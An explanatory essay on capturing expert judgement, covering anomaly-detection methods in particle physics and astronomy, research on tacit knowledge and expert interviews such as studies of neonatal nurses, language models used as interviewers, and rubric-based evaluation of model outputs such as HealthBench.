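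Delay does less harm with telescope archives, but it still matters. The Fink service found 33 supernova candidates in its first year, but 29 of them had faded before anyone noticed them in the data, so it was too late to take the spectra that would have confirmed what they were.

Since 2024 CMS has also run triggers with no particular target. One of them, AXOL1TL, is a small neural network trained on crossings recorded at random. Its input is the summary from the first stage, which lists the momentum and direction of the main jets (sprays of particles), muons, electrons and photons. During training the network learned to compress this list into a code of a few numbers and rebuild the list from it. The codes for ordinary crossings lie close together, so the distance of a new crossing's code from their centre can measure how unusual the crossing is. Another trigger, CICADA, does something similar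 with a map of the energy that particles deposit in the detector.

These triggers can save crossings that every entry on the menu would have rejected. But a high score doesn't show that a crossing is important, because a faulty detector channel can also produce one. Physicists still have to set the cut-off according to how much recording capacity they will give to unusual crossings. Afterwards they must work out how many of these crossings known physics would produce, which is harder when the trigger selects on a learned score than when it selects on a pair of photons.

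### Scoring rarity with random cuts

Most of the astronomical searches start from a simpler method, Isolation Forest, which *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) describes. The program draws a random sample of records, often 256, each described by numerical features such as a star's average brightness. It picks a random feature and a random cut-off between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample, then splits the sample in two. It keeps splitting each part this way until every record is alone. The splits form a tree, and the number needed to isolate a record is its path length. The program builds a hundred or more such trees and averages each record's path lengths.

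Unusual records have short paths because it takes few random splits to isolate them. Suppose that 255 records have values between 0 and 1 on some feature and one more has a value of 10. A random split between 0 and 10 lands above 1 nine times out of ten, and that single split isolates the unusual record. Isolating one of the other records takes many more splits.

The score puts path lengths on a common scale:

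score = 2^(−E[h]/c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here E[h] is the record's mean path length, n is the sample size, and c(n) is the mean path length expected for a sample of that size. H(k) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k, which programs usually approximate as the natural logarithm of k plus 0.5772. For n = 256, c is about 10.24. A record with a mean path of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.24), or 0.76. A mean path of 10.24 gives 0.5, and one of 15 gives 0.36.

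The formula does not take purpose into account, so the record with the value 10 gets the same score whether it comes from a new kind of star or a typing error.

*Improving Early Detection of Scientifically Interesting Radio Sources Using Enhanced Isolation Forest* (Thavhana, Nyirenda and Lochner, 2026) tested how well a score for how unusual an object is matches what experts find interesting. It used 1,031 objects from a radio survey that experts had rated from 1 to 5 for scientific interest, of which only 86 were rated 4 or 5. Given one interesting and one uninteresting object, an Isolation Forest with ordinary random splits ranked the interesting one higher about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A version that favoured features with a wide spread or extreme values put six interesting objects in its top ten, where chance would put fewer than one, but its overall ranking was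 slightly worse (65%). Each version was run only once, so the small differences between them mean little. In these data, rarity was a real but weak clue to scientific interest.

### Teaching a program with labels

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has made it much more important to rank cases well. Its software compares each new image with earlier ones of the same patch of sky and issues a public alert for every change. The observatory sent out its first 800,000 alerts on the night of 24 February 2026 and expects to send up to seven million a night. Its ten-year survey began at the end of June, according to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026). At 30 seconds per alert, the time Thavhana and colleagues allow for a radio source, one person would need about 6,700 hours to review the first night's alerts.

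Services called brokers, such as Fink, filter the alerts for astronomers. To make better use of the few cases a person can examine, several groups use active learning, in which the program selects the cases a person should label next. Active anomaly detection applies this method to cases ranked by how unusual they are.

Das and colleagues used an expert's labels to adjust the weights in an Isolation Forest. Each split in a tree divides the data into smaller regions. A plain Isolation Forest weights all regions equally, so a case's score depends only on path length. Their program shows the expert the top-ranked case, and the expert labels it as a true anomaly or not. The program then adjusts the regions' weights so that the labelled anomalies score above a cut-off near the top of the ranking and the other labelled cases score below it. A penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values.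 In tests with a simulated expert on eight standard datasets, this method sometimes found twice as many anomalies as the plain version with the same number of labels.

Sreejith and Nichol (2026), in *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*, tested three newer programs that use labels in quite different ways.

PineForest replaces whole trees. It starts with 256 random trees and shows the expert the highest-ranked object, which the expert labels "anomaly" or "regular". It then scores every tree against all the labels so far. For example, a tree scores well if it isolates a labelled anomaly in three splits and a labelled regular object in twelve, and badly if it does the reverse. The program replaces the worst trees with new random ones, ranks all the objects again and shows the expert the one now ranked highest. It still ranks objects by how easily the trees isolate them, but it keeps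 the trees that more easily isolate objects like those the expert has labelled anomalies.

Astronomaly keeps the original measure of rarity and adds a second model. An Isolation Forest ranks the objects by rarity, and the expert rates some of them from 0 to 5 for interest. The second model learns to predict these ratings from the objects' features. Because its predictions are less reliable for objects unlike any the expert has rated, the program adjusts them according to how close each object is to the rated ones. Objects in parts of the data the expert has not yet seen can therefore still rank highly.

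Protege, an extension of Astronomaly, doesn't need a measure of rarity. The expert again rates objects from 0 to 5, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the rating of every other object and how uncertain each prediction is. The program then suggests objects with high predicted ratings and some whose predicted ratings are very uncertain. After each round of ratings, it refits the model and makes new suggestions.

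Sreejith and Nichol gave each program 100 labels for each of two tasks and retrained it after every label. The first task was to find variable stars among 430,431 light curves (records of an object's brightness over time) from a survey camera in California. The second was to find merging or disturbed galaxies among 283,354 images from the Euclid space telescope. They then looked at the next 100 objects in each program's final ranking, without any more training.

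| Found among the objects inspected | PineForest | Astronomaly | Protege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable stars, first 100 light curves | 78 | 38 | 83 |
| Artefacts, first 100 light curves | 20 | 54 | 14 |
| Variable stars, next 100 light curves | 56 | 3 | 86 |
| Disturbed galaxies, first 100 images | 70 | 29 | 19 |
| Disturbed galaxies, next 100 images | 43 | 23 | 22 |

Protege did best on the stars and worst on the first 100 galaxies, so a program's performance on one kind of data is a poor guide to its performance on another. Sreejith and Nichol suggest that Protege's model may need more positive examples when each object has many features (11 for the light curves and 41 for the images).

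These methods depend on random choices, so the large gaps in the table are more trustworthy than the small ones. A difference between 83 and 78 could easily be luck. In *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection*, Semenikhin, Kornilov and colleagues (2024) ran a plain Isolation Forest three times on about 67 million light curves, changing only the random starting point. The top 100 objects included 11 artefacts in one run, 48 in another and 22 in the third.

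The initial rankings also affected the comparison. Sreejith and Nichol checked where each program ranked 50 known RR Lyrae stars, which pulsate regularly, before it had any labels. The median rank was 57 in PineForest's list and 1,199 in the list that Astronomaly and Protege shared, though both lists came from versions of Isolation Forest. After training that began with 15 other RR Lyrae stars as examples, the median was 34.5 for both PineForest and Protege but 665.5 for Astronomaly. Protege improved this much from the same list, so Astronomaly's poor results on the light curves must have had more to do with how it used the labels than with its initial ranking.

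Feedback doesn't always filter out even obvious artefacts. Semenikhin and colleagues also ran the method of Das and colleagues three times, with an expert rejecting artefacts, and 98 of the 300 objects it showed were artefacts, against 81 for the plain Isolation Forest. Artefacts are so varied that rejecting one kind may not help to filter out another. The team then trained a classifier on 3,311 objects that its experts had labelled over about six years, and added the classifier's score as a feature. With that feature, the number of artefacts fell to 58 without feedback and 39 with it, so the experts' old labels made their new ones more useful.

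### The features limit the search

The programs in the comparison all worked from features that the researchers had prepared. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (Lochner, 2026) argues that the choice of features determines which kinds of oddity a search can find. In an early test of Astronomaly, the features came from ellipses fitted to the shapes of galaxies. They recorded nothing about colour, so even with more labels, the program could not have distinguished a galaxy with an ordinary shape and a very strange colour from ordinary galaxies. Volunteers looking at pictures, by contrast, were the first to notice the compact, star-forming galaxies now known as Green Peas.

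Choosing features is thus another form of choosing cues, which experts are supposed to excel at. Networks can now learn the features instead, but Lochner describes two ways this can go wrong. In one project, a network learned to predict the next point in a light curve, so that a badly wrong prediction would reveal an anomaly. But the network was so flexible that it could fit almost any source, including the strange ones. In another project, learned features grouped odd-looking galaxies together much better than the ellipses had, but the groups were deep inside the cloud of data, surrounded by other galaxies. Isolation Forest could not pick them out because it detects records with empty space around them. Features that describe the galaxies better can therefore make a search for outliers worse, which is why Lochner's group developed a program that learns directly which objects are interesting.

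The anomaly triggers at CMS have the same kind of limit. AXOL1TL works from the jets, muons and other objects that the first stage has identified, so it cannot detect an unusual signal that is missing from those objects.

Cleaning the data can also hide unusual cases. Before their galaxy test, Sreejith and Nichol removed 43,288 images as likely artefacts, partly with a classifier trained on their own labels. The artefacts would otherwise have swamped the results, but the cleaning probably also removed any real object that looked like a camera fault.

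### Is being interesting a fact about the object?

The SNAD team holds that what counts as an anomaly depends on the expert and the task. A supernova specialist may overlook an odd feature in the light curve of a Cepheid (a type of pulsating star) that a Cepheid specialist would recognise at once. Flares on small red stars are well known, but a project that needs a catalogue of them would still search for them.

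The odd feature of the Cepheid is in the light curve whoever looks at it, but astronomers differ in their ability to see it. The specialist could presumably show it to the supernova expert, who would then agree that it was odd. With the flares, however, two astronomers may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to spend an evening on one, because they are working on different questions.

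Fink has the most direct data on such disagreement. Volunteers can mark objects on its nightly list as "anomalous" or "nominal", and by late January 2026, 31 of them had given about 1,500 ratings. Dwarf novae, double stars that flare up repeatedly, were the largest class in both groups. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues take this as a sign that experts define anomalies differently, and they plan to build models for individual users.

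They may be right, but these counts don't prove it. The counts are totals for dwarf novae as a class, and dwarf novae are not all alike. Many are routine, but one that the service flagged on its first night turned out to be a rare helium-rich system, which any specialist would be glad to have. Volunteers with identical tastes could therefore have produced the same split by approving the rare ones and rejecting the rest. Separating the two explanations would require several people's reactions to the same alerts.

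Whether an unusual event is important depends on what the observations are for. In the late 1960s, American Vela satellites monitoring for radiation from secret nuclear tests picked up gamma-ray bursts from deep space. The same measurements that were false alarms for monitoring a test ban revealed a new phenomenon to astronomers.

Whether an object is interesting depends on its properties, what people already know and what they are trying to do. For a given purpose, the judgement can still be right or wrong. It can also go out of date, because a tenth example usually teaches less than the first. A model trained on labels from several experts with different purposes may learn an average that suits none of them, so anyone collecting labels should record who gave each one and what that person was looking for.

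### Missing what the expert would not expect

Jocelyn Bell Burnell discovered the first pulsar in 1967, as a graduate student, by going carefully through all her data and noticing something odd. The Rubin Observatory produces too much data for anyone to do this. If astronomers train a program to show them what they already find interesting, it may learn to filter out the next discovery of that kind.

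How these programs work gives some grounds for the worry. Das and colleagues plotted the cases their program chose and found that it moved towards regions where the expert had confirmed anomalies and away from regions where the expert had called the outliers ordinary. They also warn that setting one of the program's parameters very high reduces exploration. At Fink, the volunteers agreed that eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that pass in front of each other, were not anomalies. After retraining, most of the eclipsing binaries they had marked dropped out of the top ranks, as the volunteers wanted. But an earlier search had ranked several atypical eclipsing binaries among its top outliers. A similar pair might now rank low if its features were close to those of ordinary eclipsing binaries.

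Lochner replies that Protege can learn a fairly general sense of what is interesting and recommend objects that its user had not considered. An experiment by Sreejith and Nichol gives this some support. Sreejith labelled 1,800 galaxy images with Protege, about as many as it could handle on a laptop, and passed the labels to PineForest to guide a search through another 8,200. Sreejith found 799 unusual objects in the 10,000 images and sorted them into eight categories drawn up during the inspection. After a second look, the objects included 202 ring galaxies and 29 definite or possible gravitational lenses, in which the gravity of one galaxy bends the light of another behind it. Neither program had been given a description of a lens. Nine of the possible lenses were missing from the published Euclid lens catalogues that the pair searched.

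This is good evidence that feedback can lead to kinds of object that nobody specified at the start. It is weaker evidence that feedback can lead to truly unexpected objects, because astronomers already knew about lenses and ring galaxies and could recognise them on sight. The 202 peculiar galaxies that fitted no other category come closer to being unexpected. Sreejith was also labelling for unusual shapes in general. By contrast, when the two researchers started the programs with only RR Lyrae stars, 59 of Protege's first 100 suggestions after training were RR Lyrae stars, as were 46 of PineForest's. How narrow a search becomes seems to depend a good deal on how narrowly the expert labels.

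Nobody knows what the galaxy search missed. Measuring its recall, the share of important cases it found, would require someone to look at a sample of the images that the programs never suggested. Lawyers who use similar tools to search documents do this check, and astronomers could too.

The loss from feedback also has to be measured against what people would see without it. If a plain Isolation Forest ranking puts an unexpected object in 50,000th place, people will miss it anyway, because no one will get that far down the list. Feedback does harm only when it pushes down something that would otherwise have been near the top, and the top of a plain list may be half artefacts. Rules written in advance are more rigid than feedback, because an alarm review or a trigger menu cannot respond to anything outside its list until somebody adds it.

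An easy precaution is to reserve part of the expert's time for cases that the feedback did not choose. Fink could, for instance, fill eight of its ten nightly places from the trained ranking and two from the plain one. Random picks would help estimate how many fairly common cases the system misses, but they are very unlikely to include rare ones. If a new kind of event accounted for one alert in a million, an astronomer who checked two random alerts a night would wait about 1,400 years on average to see one. The plain ranking could bring one up much sooner, if the features capture what is odd about it.

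## Whether experts can say how they know what matters

An astronomer can mark an object as interesting without explaining why, but engineers who review a plant's alarms have to write down what each alarm is for. Written reasons are useful in oversight because other people can read, dispute and correct them. According to a well-known argument, experts cannot give such reasons for their most important judgements, so a machine cannot acquire those judgements at all.

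### The argument from tacit knowledge

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An expert's sense of what matters is tacit. It shows in what the expert does, but the expert has not put it into words.
2. Nobody can put tacit knowledge into words.
3. A machine can use only what somebody has put into words.
4. Therefore no machine can acquire an expert's sense of what matters.

The usual source for the idea that experts can't fully say how they know things is *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands but can't say how they do it. He acknowledged that police had begun to give witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features, which helped them convey a face quite well. He replied that the witnesses had known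 the face before they had any means of conveying it, and that they still couldn't say how they matched a remembered nose to a picture. The reply is fair, but in making it Polanyi concedes that how much people can tell depends partly on the help they get.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, used the point to argue against computers in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They described five stages of skill. A novice driver follows rules about features that anyone can recognise, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also uses cues learned from experience, such as the sound of the engine. A competent driver notices so many things that he has to choose a plan to decide which matter. A proficient driver sees what is important without choosing a plan, but still has to think about what to do. An expert responds without deliberating. The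 brothers concluded that an expert who is asked for rules has to think like a beginner again, and will give the interviewer the rules that beginners learn.

*From beginner to expert*, a 1992 study of 105 critical care nurses, applied this scheme and found that nurses at different levels noticed different things and acted on them differently. The study supports the claim that experience changes what seems important, but it is poor evidence that experts can't describe the change, since much of its data came from the nurses' own accounts of cases from their work.

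### Why knowledge goes unsaid

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into knowledge that happens to be unsaid, knowledge held in the body, and knowledge held by a community.

Collins calls the first of these relational, because it goes unsaid as a result of relations between people. They may be keeping a secret, assume that everyone knows, or not realise that a detail matters. In the early 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that none had succeeded from published articles alone. One electrical lead had to be short, and some scientists got this right only because they had copied the layout of a working laser, without knowing that the length mattered. Collins also describes "mismatched saliences", where the speaker and the listener pay attention to different features, so the speaker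 never mentions the one the listener needs. People can state relational knowledge once somebody asks the right question.

Riding a bicycle is the standard example of knowledge held in the body, which Collins calls somatic. Polanyi worked out that to correct a given lean, the rider must steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curve needs to be only a quarter as sharp. Cyclists can't calculate fast enough to use this rule. Collins attributes this to the limits of human brains and bodies, and thinks a machine that calculates quickly could follow the rule.

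Riding through city traffic also requires knowing things like what a driver's glance means in that city. Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge. It belongs to a community and changes with it, and people learn it by living there. He regards it as the only kind of tacit knowledge that nobody can fully state or build into a machine, unless the machine somehow takes part in social life.

The premise that nobody can put tacit knowledge into words is therefore false of relational knowledge and perhaps true of collective knowledge. It is also false of somatic knowledge, because somebody can state the rule, although the performer can't use it. An expert's sense of what matters probably includes all three kinds. A nurse who knows that a steady arterial pulse contradicts an alarm for a stopped heart can easily say so. Knowing how urgent a particular unit considers a call at three in the morning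 is closer to the collective knowledge that local drivers have. Language models have learned a great deal of what communities write down, which makes Collins's limit less clear than it was in 2010, but a hospital unit writes down few of its habits.

### Learning without an explanation

The premise that a machine can use only what somebody has put into words was true of most of the programs the Dreyfuses were criticising, but it is not true of programs that learn from examples. Engineers train a face recognition system on many labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers until pictures of the same person give similar results. Such systems now recognise faces better than most people do, though nobody explained to them how to do it. Goldberg's models of his psychologists also learned from examples, since he never asked the psychologists for their rules.

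This means the argument fails as a proof, but learning from examples also has limits. A program that learns this way misses whatever nobody recorded and can copy the expert's mistakes. Because nobody has written down the reasons, nobody can examine them and object. So it still matters how much of their knowledge experts can put into words.

### How well people report their own thinking

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and offer a plausible theory instead. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers picked what they thought was the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The pair on the far left was chosen by 12% of them, and the pair on the far right by 40%. None of the shoppers mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had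 played a part when the researchers asked directly. An expert who has to explain why a fault is serious may likewise give the textbook's explanation instead of the actual cause of the judgement.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can usually report what they are attending to while they are attending to it. They do much worse when asked afterwards why they did something, because the answer may never have been in their thoughts. The shoppers presumably never thought about position. Ericsson and two colleagues later reviewed 94 comparisons and found that thinking aloud barely affected how well people performed, which suggests that it doesn't disturb their thinking much.

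The reply holds for some reports, but it is harder to apply to those of experts. Ericsson and Simon accepted that practice makes a process automatic, and that people then no longer attend to its intermediate steps. People may therefore notice less of how they do a task as they get better at it.

Richard Clark, an educational psychologist at the University of Southern California, worked with surgeons to measure how much they leave out when they explain a procedure. In a study published in 2012, trauma surgeons described how to insert a temporary shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Those who simply described the procedure omitted nearly 70% of the decision steps. For a second study, in 2014, Clark's group filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck, and compared the lessons with a master list of 46 steps.

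| Kind of step | Number on the master list | Average share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

These figures come from very few people, and the one for decisions is based on a list of only five. The master list was drawn from detailed interviews with surgeons, so it leaves out any step that none of them mentioned. Some surgeon had therefore stated each of the missing steps. In interviews, the three teachers described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after follow-up questions. Prompting thus recovered about two-fifths of what they had left out, and other surgeons supplied the rest. Since surgeons could put these steps into words, most of this knowledge was tacit only in Collins's relational sense.

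### The bottleneck in expert systems

Programmers had met the same problem in the 1970s, when they tried to build expert systems, programs that reason from an expert's knowledge written as if-then rules. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, called acquiring knowledge the field's critical bottleneck. Gavrilova and Andreeva (2012), in *Knowledge elicitation techniques in a knowledge management context*, report that builders needed a great deal of time and money to get enough good knowledge out of experts, who were busy and expensive. Elicitation therefore became a research subject of its own.

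Although the systems failed, the rules that experts stated could match experts' performance on a narrow problem. MYCIN, a Stanford program with several hundred rules, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists judged 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

When William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he found that the rules left out the reasoning behind them. One rule about the likely cause of meningitis checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, so that the program would not ask whether a small child drank too much. The rule did not include this reason or any explanation of why alcoholism was relevant to meningitis. The program could use the doctors' sense of which questions were worth asking because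 it was built into the order of the conditions, but students could not learn it from the rule.

Rules also needed constant work. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to check and complete customers' computer orders, grew from fewer than 800 rules in 1980 to more than 3,000 within about four years, partly because the company kept changing its products.

Some of the difficulty has little to do with tacit knowledge. Gavrilova and Andreeva point out that employees need motivation and opportunity as well as ability to share what they know, and that they often lack one of these. They recommend having an analyst draw the knowledge out, because experts seldom write it down on their own. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, add that the wrong people often get interviewed, because senior staff are too busy, less talkative experts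 dislike the process, and organisations may mistake rank or length of service for skill.

### The critical decision method

Gary Klein and his colleagues developed a better way to question experts while working with fire commanders for the US Army. The researchers had asked how the commanders chose between options, and were surprised to hear that they had rarely considered more than one at a time. Klein and MacGregor give the example of a rescuer who had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass and never compared one option with another. He realised the usual harness would not work, rejected a second piece of standard equipment, then thought of a ladder belt, imagined using it, and went ahead.

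On Klein's account, a commander's decision depends mainly on recognising what kind of situation he is in, before he chooses what to do. Once he recognises it, he knows what he can achieve, which cues to monitor, what to expect next and what people usually do. An interviewer who asks for reasons for the choice will miss most of this, so interviewers using the critical decision method ask about the situation instead.

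Klein and MacGregor first choose a real incident, difficult enough that an ordinary practitioner might have got it wrong but not completely new to the expert. Experts handle routine cases automatically and can say little about them, and a completely new problem shows only how they reason without experience. The expert then tells the interviewer the whole story without interruption, which preserves the expert's own emphasis and establishes the interviewer as a listener.

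Next, the two of them build a timeline of the events and the information available at each point. Going through the events again clears up contradictions and may bring back details that the first telling left out. The interviewer marks the decision points, where someone could reasonably have acted or read the situation differently.

The interviewer then asks what the expert was seeing and hearing at each decision point, what they expected to happen next, and what would have changed their mind. In a last pass, the interviewer varies the story and asks, among other things, what a less experienced person would have missed or misread. That question is especially useful for oversight because it prompts the expert to name cues that are easy to overlook.

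The interview design reflects much of both sides of the dispute about self-reports. Kahneman and Klein accept Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people can't reliably explain their decisions, and treat the interviews as evidence from which researchers draw their own inferences. Interviewers mostly ask what the expert noticed, which Ericsson and Simon thought people could report. But they ask about events weeks or years in the past, and Ericsson and Simon trusted memory much less than thinking aloud. A commander who knows that the floor collapsed may remember the warning signs as clearer than they were.

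### What the neonatal nurses noticed

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method in a 1993 study of experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care. The nurses seemed able to tell that a premature baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening infection, before blood tests confirmed it. When the researchers asked how, the nurses at first could not say, and some put it down to intuition.

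In one of the incidents, two nurses saw the same baby. Linda, an experienced nurse who was new to neonatal care, had noticed that a heel prick was still bleeding, that the baby's colour was slightly off and that its belly was a little rounded. Its temperature also kept drifting down, so she turned up the heat in the incubator. She had an ordinary explanation for each sign. Darlene, who had years of experience with newborns, walked past and thought the baby looked wrong. She examined it, considered the signs together and called a doctor, who started antibiotics at once. A blood test later confirmed sepsis.

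Linda had noticed the cues but did not know that together they meant infection. Dawes held that experts choose cues well and combine them badly, yet Darlene's advantage over Linda lay largely in combining them. This is a single case, chosen because it turned out well, so it can't overturn his statistics. Nobody counted the babies who looked wrong to Darlene and were fine.

From all the interviews, the researchers drew 70 cues to infection, 25 of which were absent from the medical and training literature of the time. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Klein later gave the example that infected adults tend to become irritable, whereas infected premature babies become less irritable. If a baby that has always cried when a nurse lifted it to be weighed does not cry one day, that is a cause for alarm. According to Kahneman and Klein, a follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses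 at another hospital, and the researchers who ran it used them in a training programme for new nurses.

This is strong evidence that some tacit knowledge can be stated. The nurses had been unable to explain their judgements, but after a couple of hours of good questions they gave details that no textbook contained. It is weaker evidence that all 25 cues are valid. The nurses mostly recalled babies who turned out to be infected, and those cases can't show how often healthy babies have the same signs. To find that out, a hospital would have to record the cues for every baby and see which ones fell ill.

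Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, partly addressed this problem. Militello interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced ones about necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a newborn's bowel dies. Each interview lasted an hour and a half to two hours. After a nurse described a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, the interviewer asked for one in which she had suspected it wrongly and another in which she had missed it. The stories contained 117 points at which a nurse's view of the baby changed. Militello sorted these by how worried the nurse was and counted the cues mentioned at each.

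An increase in the baby's girth, for example, came up at 29% of the points where concern was lowest, 45% at the next level, 44% at the third and only 19% where it was highest. A swelling belly therefore says little about how ill the baby is. Its significance depends on what else is happening, and by the time a nurse is most worried she is reacting to other signs. Nursing texts often listed the signs without saying which came early and which late. From the interviews Militello was able to write down the nurses' rule:

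- One or two early signs in the gut, such as a growing girth or traces of blood in the stool: watch for more of them and for signs of infection.
- Two or more early gut signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity: tell a doctor or the charge nurse, so that someone can stop feeding and examine the baby.
- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen: call a doctor immediately.

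A programmer could put most of this into a monitor in an afternoon, but one of the listed signs of infection is simply the "look of the baby". The interviews turned a vague unease into a fairly precise rule, but this part of it is still vague. A person can teach that sign only by showing a learner many babies, and a machine could learn it only from pictures or something similar.

Militello expected the less experienced nurses to use different strategies from the experts but found few differences. All five of the less experienced nurses had worked as nurses for at least two years, which may have been long enough to learn the same strategies. With only five, the study could also easily have missed a difference. The result leaves open whether the method captured what distinguished the experts or only what any competent nurse on the unit knew.

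The research on nurses is limited overall. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review, found only eight separate studies. One likely reason is the time the interviews take. For a single disease, Militello used roughly 28 to 38 hours of nurses' time on 19 interviews, which then had to be transcribed and coded.

### Language models as interviewers

A language model might remove much of this cost, because it can interview any number of experts at any hour for very little money. Developers could then use the answers to write standards for scoring an AI system's outputs, among other things. The published tests are still far from showing that a model can do what Crandall and Getchell-Reiter did.

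*Data Therapist* (2025) describes a system in which a language model examines a dataset and questions an expert on it, for instance about where the data came from and how far to trust them. The system stores the answers in a structured form that people or programs can use to design charts. The paper reports a trial with pairs of experts from several fields and analyses how they reasoned about their data. The analysis is useful for design, but the study did not measure how much a skilled human interviewer would have learned from the same people.

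Zuin and colleagues (2025) measured how completely a language model could reconstruct the description of a dataset by questioning a company's employees one after another. The model recovered 94.9% of the full knowledge, but the employees were simulated, and the researchers had given them the facts to be found. The result shows that a model can track down information scattered around an organisation, but not whether it can help someone state what they have never put into words.

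In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they use AI. Of those interviewed, 65% said AI's main role was to help them with their work, as opposed to doing it for them. When the company analysed conversations in which people actually used Claude, only 47% fitted that description. Even a fluent interviewer collects self-reports, which may differ from what people do. The gap doesn't measure how inaccurate these self-reports were, because the two groups were not the same people.

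Another approach is to use a model to study what experts do instead of interviewing them. Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, proposes systems that would record experts' reactions to weak signals over long periods, model those reactions, and ask the experts whether the interpretations make sense. Yuan also proposes a new profession to look after these systems. The work is a vision paper and reports no experiment. Its proposed signals, such as "coherence degradation" and "rhythm disruption", are much vaguer than a heel prick that keeps bleeding, and someone would have to define them before anyone could test the idea.

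In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), Cho, Funk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, 320 short conversations in which a pupil makes a mistake in mathematics, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's reply. The model wrote a list of steps describing how the experts think. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step framework that an earlier team had built from interviews with four expert tutors. In the experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics responded to pupils' mistakes, some with one of these guides and some with none.

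With no guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on a ten-point scale. With the framework from the interviews, they scored 0.43 points below. With the model's steps, they scored about the same as the experts (0.09 points above, well within the margin of error). Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi, since guidance inferred from what experts do worked better than guidance based on what experts say.

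However, the model's guide clearly beat the interview framework only on caring, one of the two qualities that GPT-4o scored. On the other, usefulness, the difference was too small to tell from chance. The model's guide includes instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort and finish with encouragement, while the interview framework lists encouragement as one option among many. Novices who have just read that they should praise the pupil will do so and gain points for caring. Praising the pupil is good advice for a tutor, but experts would have little trouble putting it into words.

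A companion test casts more doubt on the measure. In that test, GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, and the scores also counted how human they sounded. The real experts' replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than those GPT-4o wrote without guidance. A guide the model produced without seeing any of the conversations did about as well as the framework from the interviews. Either the scores barely reflect what makes these teachers expert, or the model had already learned most of it from its training text. A better test would be to interview the same experts whose replies the model studies, and then check whether the pupils solve the next problem.

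## Written criteria, by experts and by models

Once experts have said what matters, someone has to write it down in a form that a machine can apply to thousands of cases. For language model outputs, that form is usually a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria with four properties. The criteria are written out and organised, for example with some weighted more than others. Each criterion covers a separate part of what makes an output good, and its wording lets different people check it and reach the same verdict.

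Rubrics come from teaching. A teacher who gives an essay a single mark, such as 7 out of 10, is grading holistically, and one who gives separate marks for argument, evidence and style is using an analytic rubric. An atomic rubric divides quality further into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the essay states its thesis in the first paragraph. Rubrics for language models are often atomic, because a model can check one small point at a time.

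Using a rubric takes three kinds of judgement: choosing the criteria, deciding how much each one counts, and judging whether a particular output meets them. Adding up the results is simple arithmetic. The same person need not make all three judgements, and someone who is good at choosing criteria may apply them inconsistently, much as Dawes found with experts and cues.

### How physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria

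The best-known expert rubrics for language models belong to HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions that OpenAI published in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Physicians also gave each criterion a weight between −10 and +10, positive for things a good answer should do and negative for things it should avoid. GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program then divides the answer's total points by the maximum possible.

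Suppose a man writes that he has chest pain spreading to his arm. A physician might give an answer 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance at once, 5 for telling him to stop what he is doing and rest, 3 for using plain language, and −8 for suggesting that he wait to see whether the pain passes. The maximum is 18 points. An answer that tells him in plain language to call an ambulance at once, but not to rest, gets 13 points, or 72%. One that tells him in plain language only to stop and rest gets 8 points, or 44%. If it also suggests that he wait and see, its score falls to 0.

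With equal weights, the first two answers would tie, since each meets two of the three positive criteria. Equal weights did well in Dawes's forecasting tasks, but they are a poor choice when one omission could kill someone and another is a matter of style. Unequal weights only partly solve this problem, because enough minor points can still make up for a missing essential one.

Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent this in ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical test with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each. An answer that meets fewer than ten criteria gets no credit. But all 30 count equally, so an answer can reach the threshold while leaving out the most important point. They acknowledge that their scoring does not reflect how serious an error is.

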